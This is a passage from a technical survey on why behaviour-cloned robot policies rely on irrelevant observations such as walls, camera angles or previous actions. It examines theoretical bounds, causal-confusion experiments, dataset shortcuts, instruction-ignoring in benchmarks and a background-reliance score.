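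This guarantee compares the policy with whoever produced the data. If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, and we want the policy to match the expert without those mistakes, the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, as Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*.

*Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (Wang, 2025) applies a related bound to neural networks, limiting the gap between a policy's loss on its training examples and its average loss on new ones. The bound is tighter when the network's internal summary of the input contains less information beyond what the action reveals. If the 20 variables are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, and the expert closes the gripper half the time, a summary of all 20 contains 19 bits of this extra information. A summary of only the four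 relevant variables contains three. But this version of the bound requires the summary to be fixed before training, and Wang points out that a small gap is of little use if the training loss is high.

All these bounds apply only when scenes occur as often as they did in training. If every training scene had a white wall, a rule that copies the expert in front of white walls and freezes in front of grey ones has zero error. More demonstrations in front of white walls would never reveal this failure.

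### Coverage

What a policy does in front of a grey wall depends on the combinations of U and V in the data. Training can reduce only one part of the expected log loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. Under the assumption, that divergence is

Σ p(u, v, l) × KL( π*(· | u, l) ‖ π_θ(· | u, v, l) ),

where the sum runs over all scenes and instructions and p is their frequency in training. No term can be negative, so the total is smallest when the learned policy matches the expert in every scene with a positive frequency. If every combination of U and V occurs under each instruction, the exact minimiser therefore ignores V everywhere. A combination that never occurs has a weight of zero, and the loss allows the policy to do anything there.

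The combinations can be rare, as long as they all occur. When the blind matched the cup's side in 90% of recordings, U and V were strongly correlated, but all four combinations appeared, so the exact minimiser reaches for the cup every time. Xing and colleagues say that policies learn shortcuts when relevant and irrelevant factors are dependent in the training data. Such dependence doesn't harm the exact minimiser if coverage is complete. Their claim is more plausible for real networks, which train on limited data and don't reach the exact minimum.

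With limited data, the rare combinations may be missing. If the blind matches the cup 99% of the time, 50 demonstrations have about a 60% chance of containing no exception.

Training can also go wrong when the data include the exceptions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, each with 300 input numbers and a label of +1 or −1. One input always equalled the label. Another was ten times as large and had the label's sign in 90% of examples. The rest were random noise. A classifier could have driven the loss towards zero using only the input that equalled the label. The trained classifier got every training example right, but it got fewer than 40% right on a new set of examples where the large input usually had the wrong sign.

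This happens because gradient descent, when many solutions fit the data perfectly, tends towards the one with the smallest weights that still separates every example by a fixed margin. A weight of 0.1 on the large input has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the perfect input, so relying on the large input and memorising the noise in the hundred or so exceptions takes smaller weights overall. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the exceptions are few enough, the noise inputs numerous enough and the shortcut large enough. Robot policies aren't linear classifiers, but they can face a similar imbalance, because a bright window can easily be a stronger signal than a small cup.

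### When the nuisance copies the relevant variable

If the blind always matches the cup's side, we can't tell from the recordings which of the two the expert used. Each is a Markov blanket on its own, because the reach is independent of either one given the other. The number of blankets multiplies if there are several copies. Two relevant variables with a perfect copy of each have four blankets, and *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) illustrates a distribution with that many.

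Whether the blanket is unique depends on the intersection property, which holds if, whenever A is independent of U given V and independent of V given U, A is also independent of the two together. The perfectly matched blind violates it. Where the property holds, the overlap between any two sufficient sets is also sufficient, as *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (2021) explains. Two different minimal sets therefore can't exist.

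A common way to guarantee the property is to assume that every combination of values has a positive probability. Raw robot observations violate this assumption because the joint readings largely determine where the arm appears in the image. The property also rarely holds for embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent their inputs, according to *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023). This is another reason to doubt the implication of Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 4.4 that the action and support tokens are the only Markov blanket.

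Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, gives an exact condition that is weaker than full coverage. When U and V have only a few values each, we can check it by drawing a table of the combinations that occur. The property holds for any action variable if we can get from each occurring combination to every other by moving along rows and columns, stopping only at combinations that occur. Suppose one combination is missing:

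| | Blind open | Blind closed |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on the left | Occurs | Occurs |
| Cup on the right | Never occurs | Occurs |

The condition holds here. When the blind is closed, the expert reaches left or right depending on the cup, so the blind can't determine the reach, and the cup's side is the unique blanket. But a policy that reaches right only when the cup is on the right and the blind is closed also fits every recording perfectly, and it reaches the wrong way in the missing scene, where the cup is on the right and the blind is open. A unique blanket therefore doesn't ensure that the cloning loss produces a policy that ignores V. To ensure that, we need a recording of the missing scene or a learner that uses as few variables as possible.

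Peters also shows that V can cause this problem without being an exact copy. In his example, the first variable lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, the second equals the first plus an error of at most 0.3, and the third depends only on the sign of the second. For a robot, this might mean that the cup is in one of two trays, a sticker is always within a few centimetres of it, and the expert only has to choose which tray to reach into. The rough position of either the sticker or the cup is enough to identify the tray. Peters knew of no method that could recover the right causal diagram from such data. Someone has to put the sticker next to the wrong tray in some recordings, because moving it slightly wouldn't help.

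### When the robot sees less than the expert

So far the learner could observe U as well as the expert could. Suppose instead a box partly hides the cup from the robot's camera, so the robot judges the cup's side correctly only 80% of the time. The expert sees the cup clearly and always reaches for it. The cup is equally likely to be on either side, the blind matches the cup's side 90% of the time, and the robot's errors are independent of the blind.

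When the robot's view of the cup and the blind point to the same side, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The cup is then on that side 97% of the time. When they disagree, the blind is right with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the robot's view with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the blind is right 69% of the time. The policy that makes the fewest mistakes therefore always follows the blind.

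A policy trained with the log loss produces these probabilities, and the robot may either take the more likely action or choose at random in proportion to them. The table shows how often the robot reaches for the correct side, both in training conditions and after someone starts opening and closing the blind at random.

| Policy | Training conditions | Random blind |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the blind, takes the more likely action | 90% | 50% |
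| Ignores the blind, takes the more likely action | 80% | 80% |
| Uses the blind, chooses in proportion | 85% | 58% |
| Ignores the blind, chooses in proportion | 68% | 68% |

The demonstrator satisfies the assumption exactly and coverage is complete, but the best cloned policy still depends on V because the learner never receives U. Someone who knows where the cup is gains nothing from the blind, but the learner has only an unreliable view of the cup, and using the blind cuts its training log loss from 0.50 to 0.25. More demonstrations would only strengthen the evidence that the blind is useful.

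A better camera reduces the dependence on the blind but doesn't remove it. If the robot judged the cup's side correctly 99% of the time, it would make the fewest mistakes by following its view of the cup. But the policy that minimises log loss would still reach toward the side it sees with a probability of about 92% when the blind disagreed with that view, compared with 99.9% when it agreed.

Puli and colleagues' linear classifier had a perfect input and failed to use it, so better training could remove the shortcut without any loss of accuracy. Here, ignoring the blind lowers accuracy by ten percentage points under training conditions. It raises accuracy only if the blind matches the cup less than 80% of the time where the robot works. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires the expert's policy to be among the learner's candidates, and no policy that lacks the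 expert's view can reproduce the expert's choices. This situation is probably common, since Sriraman and colleagues mention that human demonstrators often have more sensory input than the robots that learn from them.

A gripper's shadow can help a policy judge the gripper's height, even if the demonstrator never looked at the shadow. A person standing at the table can judge the height with two eyes, but a single camera gives a poor sense of depth. The joint readings give the gripper's height above the robot's base, but not above a table whose height varies. If a lamp shines down at 45 degrees, the horizontal distance from the gripper to its shadow equals the gripper's height above the table.

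Suppose the gripper should close 3 cm above the table, and the policy has learned to close it when the shadow is 3 cm away. If someone raises the lamp so that its light comes down at 60 degrees to the table, the shadow is 3 cm away when the gripper is still 5.2 cm up, and the gripper closes too early. Training the policy to ignore shadows would prevent this error but also remove its best measure of height with the lamp in its original position. A policy that could also detect the direction of the light could correct for the change, because the shadow, unlike the blind, is physically related to the gripper's height.

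### Recovering the relevant variables

In an appendix, de Haan and colleagues prove that a policy that matches the expert under every possible change to its observations must use the same variables as the expert. They compare two causal diagrams with arrows from observed variables to the action, one for the expert and one for the learner. They assume that both are faithful, meaning that the probabilities contain no independences beyond those the diagram implies. Suppose that, however we set the observed variables, the learner gives each action the same probability as the expert. Because we set the variables from outside, a variable can be related to the action only through an arrow from it to the action. The same variables are related to the action in both cases, so the two diagrams have the same arrows.

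This proof's premise is very demanding because it covers every setting of the variables, including scenes that nobody recorded. A robot that will meet only a few kinds of change might do well with the wrong diagram. The proof also doesn't show how to find the right diagram, and recordings alone may not reveal it, as in the hill-climbing problem. De Haan and colleagues note that the same difficulty affects anything that stays constant during a task, such as a car's windscreen frame or the goal itself.

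Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALWAM*, prove a more constructive result for world action models, which predict how a scene will change as well as choosing actions. Prediction requires information about the whole scene, including a tablecloth that has no effect on the action. They treat the observation as an unknown function of hidden variables, and the action as an unknown function of some of those variables plus random noise. Their theorem says that a model which fits the demonstrations exactly, and whose actions depend on as few hidden variables as possible, separates the relevant variables from the nuisances. More precisely, the part of the model that generates actions contains the same information as the true relevant variables, though possibly in a different form. The relevant and nuisance variables may be correlated, and nobody has to intervene on the scene. But the theorem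 requires several conditions:

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The observation determines every hidden variable | A box hides the cup |
| Every combination of hidden variables can occur | The blind always matches the cup |
| The effects of the relevant variables on the action vary enough between scenes to tell them apart | The action is the sum of two variables |
| No coincidence cancels out a dependence in the fitted model | Two effects cancel in every scene used in the proof |
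| The fitted action rule has no more dependencies than the true one | The model's designer allows too many |

The theorem therefore doesn't resolve the problems of copied variables or noisy perception, because its conditions exclude both. Cheng and colleagues point out that a sum of two variables violates the third condition. In that case, a model can use an irrelevant variable and still always be correct. Suppose the true action is s₁ + s₂, and n is the colour of the tablecloth. A model could store s₁ + s₂ + n as one variable and n as another, then subtract the second from the first. Its action would depend on two stored variables, as the true action does, but one of them would be the tablecloth's colour.

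The last condition is difficult to check, since nobody knows how many variables a human demonstrator uses. A designer can only penalise dependencies without knowing whether the penalty is about right. "Relevant" here means relevant to the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator responded to the tablecloth's colour, that colour would be among the variables to keep under the theorem.

Cheng and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 20 hidden variables, four of which affected the action. They trained a model with a penalty on dependencies and kept the four internal variables that its action rule relied on most. A linear predictor recovered the true relevant variables as well from these four as from all 20 (R² = 0.996 in both cases). The four gave essentially no more information about the nuisances than the true relevant variables did. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't test the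 theorem as stated, because the simulated actions were weighted sums of the relevant variables with weights that only grew or shrank together, which violates the third condition. Each hidden variable also had its own five observation channels, which probably made the variables easy to separate, and Cheng and colleagues used the true number, four, when choosing how many to keep.

Cheng and colleagues' robot policy adds a sparse route from the image tokens to the part that generates actions, but it also keeps the usual unrestricted route, so the theorem doesn't cover the policy. It still succeeded on average 43% of the time on 17 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 24% for the same model without the sparse route. On the four tasks where it did best, its success rate fell from 71% to 60% when it could use only the image tokens chosen by the sparse route, and to 25% when it could use only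 the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

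## Experiments on policies that use irrelevant observations

De Haan and colleagues give the best-known example of a learner that uses an observation its expert ignored. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the dashboard's brake indicator is lit, whereas the driver braked for pedestrians.

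The example is hypothetical, but such a failure could happen. Suppose the driver repeatedly cruises for 80 frames and then brakes for 20, and the indicator shows what the driver did one frame earlier. A policy that brakes whenever the indicator is lit is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 98% of frames. When the policy drives, the indicator shows the policy's own previous action. If the car sets off without braking, the indicator stays dark and the policy never brakes.

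### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this problem in five benchmark tasks by adding the previous action to the learner's input. The tasks were MountainCar, a hill-climbing problem; Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot hops forward; and the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error using rewards, so human habits could not affect the results.

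All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When the policies were run in the environment, those given the previous action as input either needed many more demonstrations than the others to reach the same reward or never reached it. In Pong, the policy given the symbol predicted the expert's moves better than the policy without it but scored lower in play. A general failure to learn would not explain this, because it would also have made the predictions worse.

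They found a similar pattern in driving policies that Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2019. These policies drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with or without a record of the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
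| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

With the history, the policy predicted the recordings better but covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. This is weaker evidence about irrelevant observations than the Atari results, because a car's past positions reveal its speed, which a driver needs to know. The table does show that adding an input can make a policy perform worse, even when the input contains useful information.

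The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to find out which variables the expert used. With n variables there are 2^n possible answers, which is 8 for the three variables in MountainCar and about a billion for the 30 numbers that describe a frame of Pong. They trained a single network to cope with all of these possibilities by hiding a random selection of variables at each training step and telling the network which ones were hidden. They then searched for the right selection in one of two ways:

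- **Trial runs.** The policy attempts the task with one selection of variables, and a linear regression over many attempts estimates how much each variable contributes to the total reward. Later attempts favour the selections that look best.
- **Expert queries.** A program finds the situations in which different selections lead to the most different actions, and the expert says what to do in them. The best selection is the one that agrees most closely with the expert's answers.

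Trial runs identified the correct variables in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts. In Pong and UpNDown, they made the policy perform as well as one that had never seen the symbol. As a check in Pong, de Haan and colleagues gave random values to the variables that their method had classified as irrelevant and redrew the frame. The ball and paddles stayed in place, and only the printed digit changed.

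Querying the expert also helped in MountainCar and Hopper, and it took far fewer queries than DAgger, an established method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the learner has reached. But it didn't work in the Atari games, perhaps because a policy that agrees more with the expert doesn't always score higher. Trial runs are also limited in practice, since they require a score for every attempt and a setting where failures do little harm.

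### Causal confusion or compounding errors

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argue that causal confounding does not explain these failures. De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause of what the learner sees now and what the expert does now. A confounder makes observational data misleading when it is not recorded, but in these experiments the learner could see every relevant variable. Behaviour cloning would therefore recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation (see "What the assumption guarantees for a cloned policy").

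On this account, the policy fails because it has too little data or because its network cannot represent the expert's rule, and feedback then makes its errors worse. Suppose a policy errs in 0.1% of the situations the expert meets, and a task lasts 100 steps. The expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if the errors don't compound, but the standard worst-case bound for compounding errors grows with the square of the task's length and allows up to 10.

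Spencer and colleagues also trained policies on similar benchmarks, using 25 demonstrations and what they describe as stronger optimisation. The table gives average rewards for five of their tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | Expert | Without the previous action | With the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
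| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

The harm that de Haan and colleagues reported did not appear in MountainCar. Rewards in Walker2d and Ant fell by 17% and 13% when the policy could see the previous action, but they varied so much between runs that neither drop is conclusive. The comparison did not include Hopper or any Atari game, so it did not test most of the original results.

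The objection is right about confounding, and Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data. But they also write that the learner comes to rely on the wrong input, namely features that predict the expert's actions well and then change once the learner is in control. Both papers therefore describe a spurious dependence, but they disagree about its cause and the best way to remove it. De Haan and colleagues themselves found that some policies recovered with more demonstrations, which fits the explanation based on limited data.

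Feedback limits how far these experiments apply to irrelevant observations such as walls and windows. The previous action is an unusual nuisance variable because it changes as soon as the policy behaves differently from the expert. The robot's actions don't change the colour of a wall, so a policy that relies on that colour may work well for months and fail only when someone repaints the wall. Tests in the original room would not reveal the problem.

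### Datasets made of separate pieces

Camera position is a nuisance of this more stable kind. Xing and colleagues suspected that the way laboratories assemble large datasets leads robot policies to use camera position and other features of the scene. They examined 27 of the smaller datasets that make up Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. They used two standard image encoders to convert the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the images were within and between datasets.

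Each dataset is far less varied than ordinary collections of photographs, and most contain fewer than ten distinct tasks. The datasets also hardly overlap, since only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks appear in more than one of them. The first image is therefore often enough to identify the laboratory, and with it the likely instructions.

Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its datasets. In the simulated test scene, all three consistently tried instead to pick up a coke can, a task found only in another of the datasets.

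They also reproduced the problem under controlled conditions in LIBERO's simulated tasks. A robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate. The training data had two parts, each with its own set of bowl positions and its own range of camera angles. The test showed each set of positions from the other part's angles. When the two ranges of angles were narrow and far apart, the policies never succeeded in the test. Wider ranges, or ranges closer together, raised success above zero for all three policies tested, including π0, which had already been trained on large robot datasets.

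More variety did not always help. In one comparison, the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten, but each of the ten tasks had its own viewpoint, so the viewpoint alone was enough to identify the task. The success rate of a policy called MiniVLA then fell to zero in the swapped scenes.

A policy that fails in a swapped scene may be using the viewpoint to choose the task, or it may be misjudging the bowl's position because the new camera angle changes where the bowl appears in the image. To distinguish the two possibilities, Xing and colleagues had people score videos of the attempts. An attempt scored 1 if the robot clearly carried out the task that went with the viewpoint in training, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully, and 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous. As the training data became more varied, this score fell before the success rate rose. The policies apparently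 stopped using the viewpoint to choose the task before they learned to do the right task well.

Xing and colleagues used the same scoring on a real robot, in the experiment where π0 followed the camera's viewpoint and ignored the instruction. The average score was 0.6, and the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. They then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints. The score fell to zero and the success rate rose to 75%, even though the new demonstrations never showed either of the original tasks from the other viewpoint. The improvement is too large to attribute to chance, but the new demonstrations also made the dataset bigger. A comparison with the same number of extra demonstrations from the original viewpoints would have shown how much of the gain came from breaking the correlation.

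These experiments show that policies can use irrelevant factors when the data encourage it. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show which cues a policy trained on a large, mixed dataset uses. Finding that out requires a way to detect reliance on irrelevant factors that have not been identified in advance.

### A score for reliance on the background

The random blurring that Zhang and colleagues use, mentioned earlier, is such a method. The calculation for one moment of a task goes as follows:

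1. Record the action a that the policy predicts from the original camera images.
2. Divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid and choose at random which cells to blur. Repeat this to get 100 different masks.
3. For each mask k, record the action a_k that the policy predicts from the partly blurred image, and calculate the squared difference between a_k and a.
4. Give each point in the image a score based on the differences that occurred when that point was blurred.

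In symbols, the score of point i is

S_i = [1 / (N(1 − p))] Σ_k (1 − m_ik) ‖a_k − a‖²,

where N is the number of masks, p is the probability that a point stays sharp, and m_ik is 1 if point i stays sharp under mask k and 0 if it is blurred. The paper calls this the interventional significance score.

The second measure, the nuisance mass ratio, uses these scores to summarise the whole image. It is the fraction of the highest-scoring 10% of the image that lies in regions the simulator has marked as nuisances. If that 10% contains 5,000 pixels and 1,500 of them show the wall, the ratio is 0.3. Zhang and colleagues expect a policy that ignores nuisances to have a ratio close to zero.

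They fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 tasks and tested it on those and on 23 others unseen in training. They ran 25 trials of each task with each of five random seeds, which are starting values for the simulator's random choices. The policy succeeded in 59% of trials on the tasks it had seen and 24% on the rest, with task averages ranging from 0% to 100%. Each combination of a task and a seed gave one ratio and one success rate, for a total of 205 pairs. The correlation between the ratio and the success rate was −0.77, so the policy tended to fail more often on tasks where more of the highest-scoring area lay in the background.

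This is the most direct evidence so far that a current policy's success is linked to how it uses irrelevant parts of the image. The benchmark's experts are scripted, so the policy cannot have copied this use of the image from them. It is less certain that the background misleads the policy, because the evidence is a correlation.

### Other explanations for the correlation

The 205 pairs contain much less information than 205 independent pairs would. In the published results, 15 of the 41 tasks had exactly the same success rate with all five seeds, and most of the others varied by only a few percentage points. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.82 to −0.71. Treating each task as one observation widens it to between −0.87 and −0.61. Zhang and colleagues also tried five cut-offs for the highest-scoring area and reported the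 one with the strongest correlation as their main result, although the other four correlations were also negative. The association is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

A more serious difficulty is that the analysis combines tasks the policy had trained on with tasks it hadn't. Unfamiliar tasks are harder, and unfamiliarity could separately raise the nuisance ratio. Based on the success rates for individual tasks, a measure that only distinguished seen tasks from unseen ones would have a correlation with success of about −0.49. Pooling the two groups could therefore produce much of the reported correlation but not all of it, so there must also be some association within the groups.

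Differences in difficulty could also explain that association. While choosing the settings for their method, Zhang and colleagues found that blurring changed the policy's actions over six times as much on unseen tasks as on seen ones, measured by the average squared difference. A policy that has not learned a task may change its actions when any part of the image is disturbed. If the background fills most of the image, much of that change will count as reliance on nuisances. The policy would then fail and have a high ratio because it had not learned the task, even if the background did not cause the failure.

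Small objects could have a similar effect because the masks are coarse. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, each grid cell is 32 pixels wide. A jar lid may fill only part of a cell, so the wall or table next to it gets the same score as the lid. The 10% cut-off adds to the problem because if a policy relied on just one of the 49 cells, about 2% of the image, most of the top 10% would have to come from other cells. Those cells would still have positive scores because they are often blurred at the same time as the important one. Tasks with small objects would then tend to have higher ratios, and they are probably also harder for a robot.

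The method can also miss a real dependence. Blurring a wall of uniform colour hardly changes it, and blurring a bright scene leaves it bright. The method might therefore give a grey wall a low score even if the policy moved differently in front of it, which is the standard example of a spurious dependence. The method is better at detecting reliance on edges, patterns and distinct objects.

Zhang and colleagues mention another limitation for tasks with several good solutions. If a blur makes the policy grip a cup by the rim instead of the handle, the squared difference is large even though either grip would work. They tested only one model, which they had fine-tuned for about two hours, on one simulated benchmark. The ratio also depends on accurate markings of the nuisance regions, which a simulator provides automatically but real images lack.

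They tested whether the score changes with the policy's behaviour. They altered only the nuisance regions of 1,000 recorded episodes, by adding texture, warping the image or covering patches, and compared the change in the map of scores with the change in the action. The correlation was 0.78 for added texture, 0.64 for warping and 0.72 for covered patches. For attention maps, a common way of showing which parts of an image a network gives most weight, the correlations were lower, at 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 respectively. This is a good reason to prefer the score to attention maps.

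But these comparisons don't include the robot's success rate. A stronger test of the causal claim would keep the task and its objects the same, change only the background, and count how many more trials fail. If failures increased more for policies with high ratios than for policies with low ones, task difficulty could not easily explain the result, because each policy would face the same tasks before and after the change.

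### Benchmarks that barely need the instruction

The assumption is that, for a given instruction, the expert's actions do not depend on irrelevant observations, so a policy can also fail by ignoring the instruction. Suppose a demonstrator always records "pick up the red cup" with a mat on the table and "pick up the bottle" without one. Given the instruction, the expert's actions do not depend on the mat. A learner, however, can use the mat instead of the instruction to determine which object to lift. If someone then puts the mat down and asks for the bottle, the robot may lift the cup.

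In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much information of this kind the images in standard benchmarks provide. They compared vision-language-action models trained without instructions to models trained with them. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the models without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the models with instructions. They repeated the comparison on the four parts of LIBERO.

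| Part of LIBERO | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

Goal is different because its ten tasks all take place in the same scene, while in the other three parts a policy can usually infer the task from the scene. A policy that picked one of Goal's ten tasks at random would succeed at most 10% of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate of the model without instructions.

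Lian and colleagues express this as an inequality,

I(L; a | o) ≤ H(L | o).

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action give about each other once the image o is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. For ten equally common tasks in one scene, that uncertainty is about 3.3 bits. If every scene has only one task, the uncertainty is zero, so the instruction cannot help predict the action and imitation gives the learner no reason to use it.

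They conclude that standard models often ignore language. The RoboCasa comparison shows only that a model can do almost as well on the benchmark without instructions, since the model that scored 44.6% was given none. A score of 47.8% is therefore little evidence of whether a model follows instructions. On Goal, the model trained with instructions must have used them to reach 97.4%. To find out whether a model ignores its instructions, we need to give it an instruction that doesn't match the familiar task for that scene.

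Lian and colleagues also trained models on two large collections of real robot recordings and tested them in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes. Models trained without instructions had a success rate close to zero in the simulator, even though their training loss was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for models trained with instructions. They attribute this to visual cues, such as lighting or background, that identify the task in the training images but are absent from the simulator. That may be right, but many of the training scenes probably allow several tasks, and a policy with no instruction would often attempt the wrong one even if it ignored the background.

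### Familiar movements under changed instructions

In 381 trials of π0.5 on LIBERO tasks, Chen and colleagues changed the instruction or the scene, usually so that the robot had to do something new. They classified its behaviour by comparing it with the demonstrations. In 69% of trials, the robot repeated a familiar movement, usually the one for the original task, sometimes the one for another training task, and occasionally a mixture. It followed the change, or nearly did, in 27% and behaved incoherently in 4%. A second person independently classified 117 of the trials and mostly agreed. GR00T-N1.7, a model with a different design, repeated familiar movements in 73% of the same trials.

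The 69% figure includes some trials in which the familiar movement could still have been correct, for example because the target had moved only 10 cm. Without those trials, the share is 87%.

Changing the wording of the instruction sometimes made the robot switch to another task it had learned, so it wasn't simply ignoring the instruction. When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it, so the robot wasn't replaying a fixed path either. But when they swapped the positions of two objects, the arm often went to where the target had been and reached for whatever was there. They combined both changes in nine trials, and in all nine the arm tracked the wrong object to its new position. The policy was using the image to guide the arm but not to find the object named in the instruction.

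At every step of a task, Chen and colleagues replaced π0.5's internal representation of the image and instruction with one computed for a different task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. With GR00T-N1.7, it did so in 121 of 200 trials. Unsurprisingly, neither model completed the other task, because the replacement also removed its up-to-date view of the scene. The results suggest that this representation helps select which familiar movement the robot makes.

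Unlike a policy that relies on a wall or a camera angle, this one ignores part of U, the position of the named object, because the instruction alone was enough to choose a movement in training. The reverse was possible in Lian and colleagues' experiments, where a policy could use the scene in place of the instruction. In both cases, the data contain two sources of the same information, and the learner can fit the demonstrations using either one.

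A low nuisance mass ratio would not rule out either problem. A robot told to pick up the bottle that reaches for the cup instead may be responding only to the cup and its own gripper, and not to the background. Experiments therefore need to test both whether irrelevant observations influence the policy and whether the policy responds when the instruction or a relevant object changes.

In the same study, both models did better under every nuisance change tested than under any change that required a new action. Their success rates were at least 42 percentage points lower after swapped positions or changed goals than on the original tasks. However, Chen and colleagues could not test new surroundings, because the files needed for that category of the benchmark were unavailable.

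## When demonstrators do depend on irrelevant observations

Many of the experiments so far used scripted experts that could not react to the background, so any reliance on it came from the learning process. Human demonstrators sometimes react to things that are irrelevant to the task, and they often know things the robot's cameras don't record. If a demonstrator reacts to something in the camera image, the robot can learn the reaction, and an engineer has to decide whether it should. If the demonstrator reacts to something outside the image, the robot can't learn that reaction, but it may learn to react to something in the image that tends to occur at the same time.

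### The cost of ignoring a real influence

Suppose V influences the demonstrator's actions, and an engineer builds a policy that cannot use V. The lowest expected log loss a policy can reach is the entropy of the action given the policy's inputs, written H. The cost of leaving out V follows in three lines:

1. Without V, the lowest loss is H(A | U, L).
2. With V, the lowest loss is H(A | U, V, L).
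3. The difference is H(A | U, L) − H(A | U, V, L) = I(A; V | U, L).

The last quantity is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information V adds about the action once U and L are known. It is zero only if the recorded actions are independent of V given U and L. A policy that ignores V does worse than the best policy that uses V by at least this amount, and imperfect training can only widen the gap.

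Suppose an engineer lists bottles as nuisances. A bottle 8 cm wide stands 5 cm to one side of the straight line from the gripper to the red cup, equally often on the left and the right. The gripper is 10 cm wide. The demonstrator swings it out 15 cm to one side of the line, choosing the bottle's side only 10% of the time. For a policy that observes the bottle, the uncertainty about the side is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits. For a policy that doesn't, left and right are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Ignoring the bottle therefore adds 0.53 bits of uncertainty, and the robot passes on the bottle's side 50% of the time instead of 10%. The gripper clears the bottle by 1 cm on that side, compared with 11 cm on the other.

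Training with squared error leads to a worse result because the policy predicts the average path, and the average of 15 cm left and 15 cm right is straight ahead. The gripper hits the bottle every time, on a path the demonstrator never took. A policy that observes the bottle averages the two routes in a 90/10 ratio and passes 12 cm from the straight line, on the clear side.

The extra squared error is the variance of the demonstrator's average action across the values of V, which is 12², or 144 cm², in this example. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) proves lower bounds of this kind on the error of networks that must give the same output for an input and its transformed versions. For example, if a classifier of handwritten digits must give the same answer when an image is turned upside down, it can't tell a 6 from a 9, though the constraint does no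 harm for 0 or 8. For classification, the error rate is at least the share of inputs whose correct label differs from the most common label among their transformed versions, as *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) restates the result.

An upside-down 4, by contrast, doesn't appear in the data, so requiring the same answer for it doesn't increase the training loss. Likewise, the added loss from ignoring V depends only on the recorded scenes. If the demonstrator always worked at a bare table, a policy that ignores bottles has no extra loss, and the engineer can't tell from training that it will hit the first bottle in its path.

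A policy can also have a serious fault even when ignoring an observation adds little to its average loss. Suppose only 5% of recordings contain a bottle, and the demonstrator goes straight to the cup in the rest. Ignoring bottles now adds 0.31 bits to the average loss, less than before. But the policy goes straight 95% of the time whether or not a bottle is there, so it hits nearly every bottle.

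In longer tasks, the errors an obstacle causes can spread beyond it. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) describes this for agents whose design assumes that rotating a scene doesn't change the value of a position. Obstacles break this symmetry, and the resulting errors in the agents' value estimates spread to the surrounding states. A cloned policy doesn't estimate values, but a wrong turn near an obstacle can still take it into scenes that the demonstrator never encountered.

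An engineer can estimate how much leaving out V worsens predictions of the demonstrator's actions by training one policy with V and one without, then comparing their log loss on held-out recordings. A gap can appear even if the demonstrator did not react to V. When a box partly hid the cup from the robot, the window blind improved the robot's predictions even though the demonstrator ignored the blind.

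### Harmless and harmful reactions

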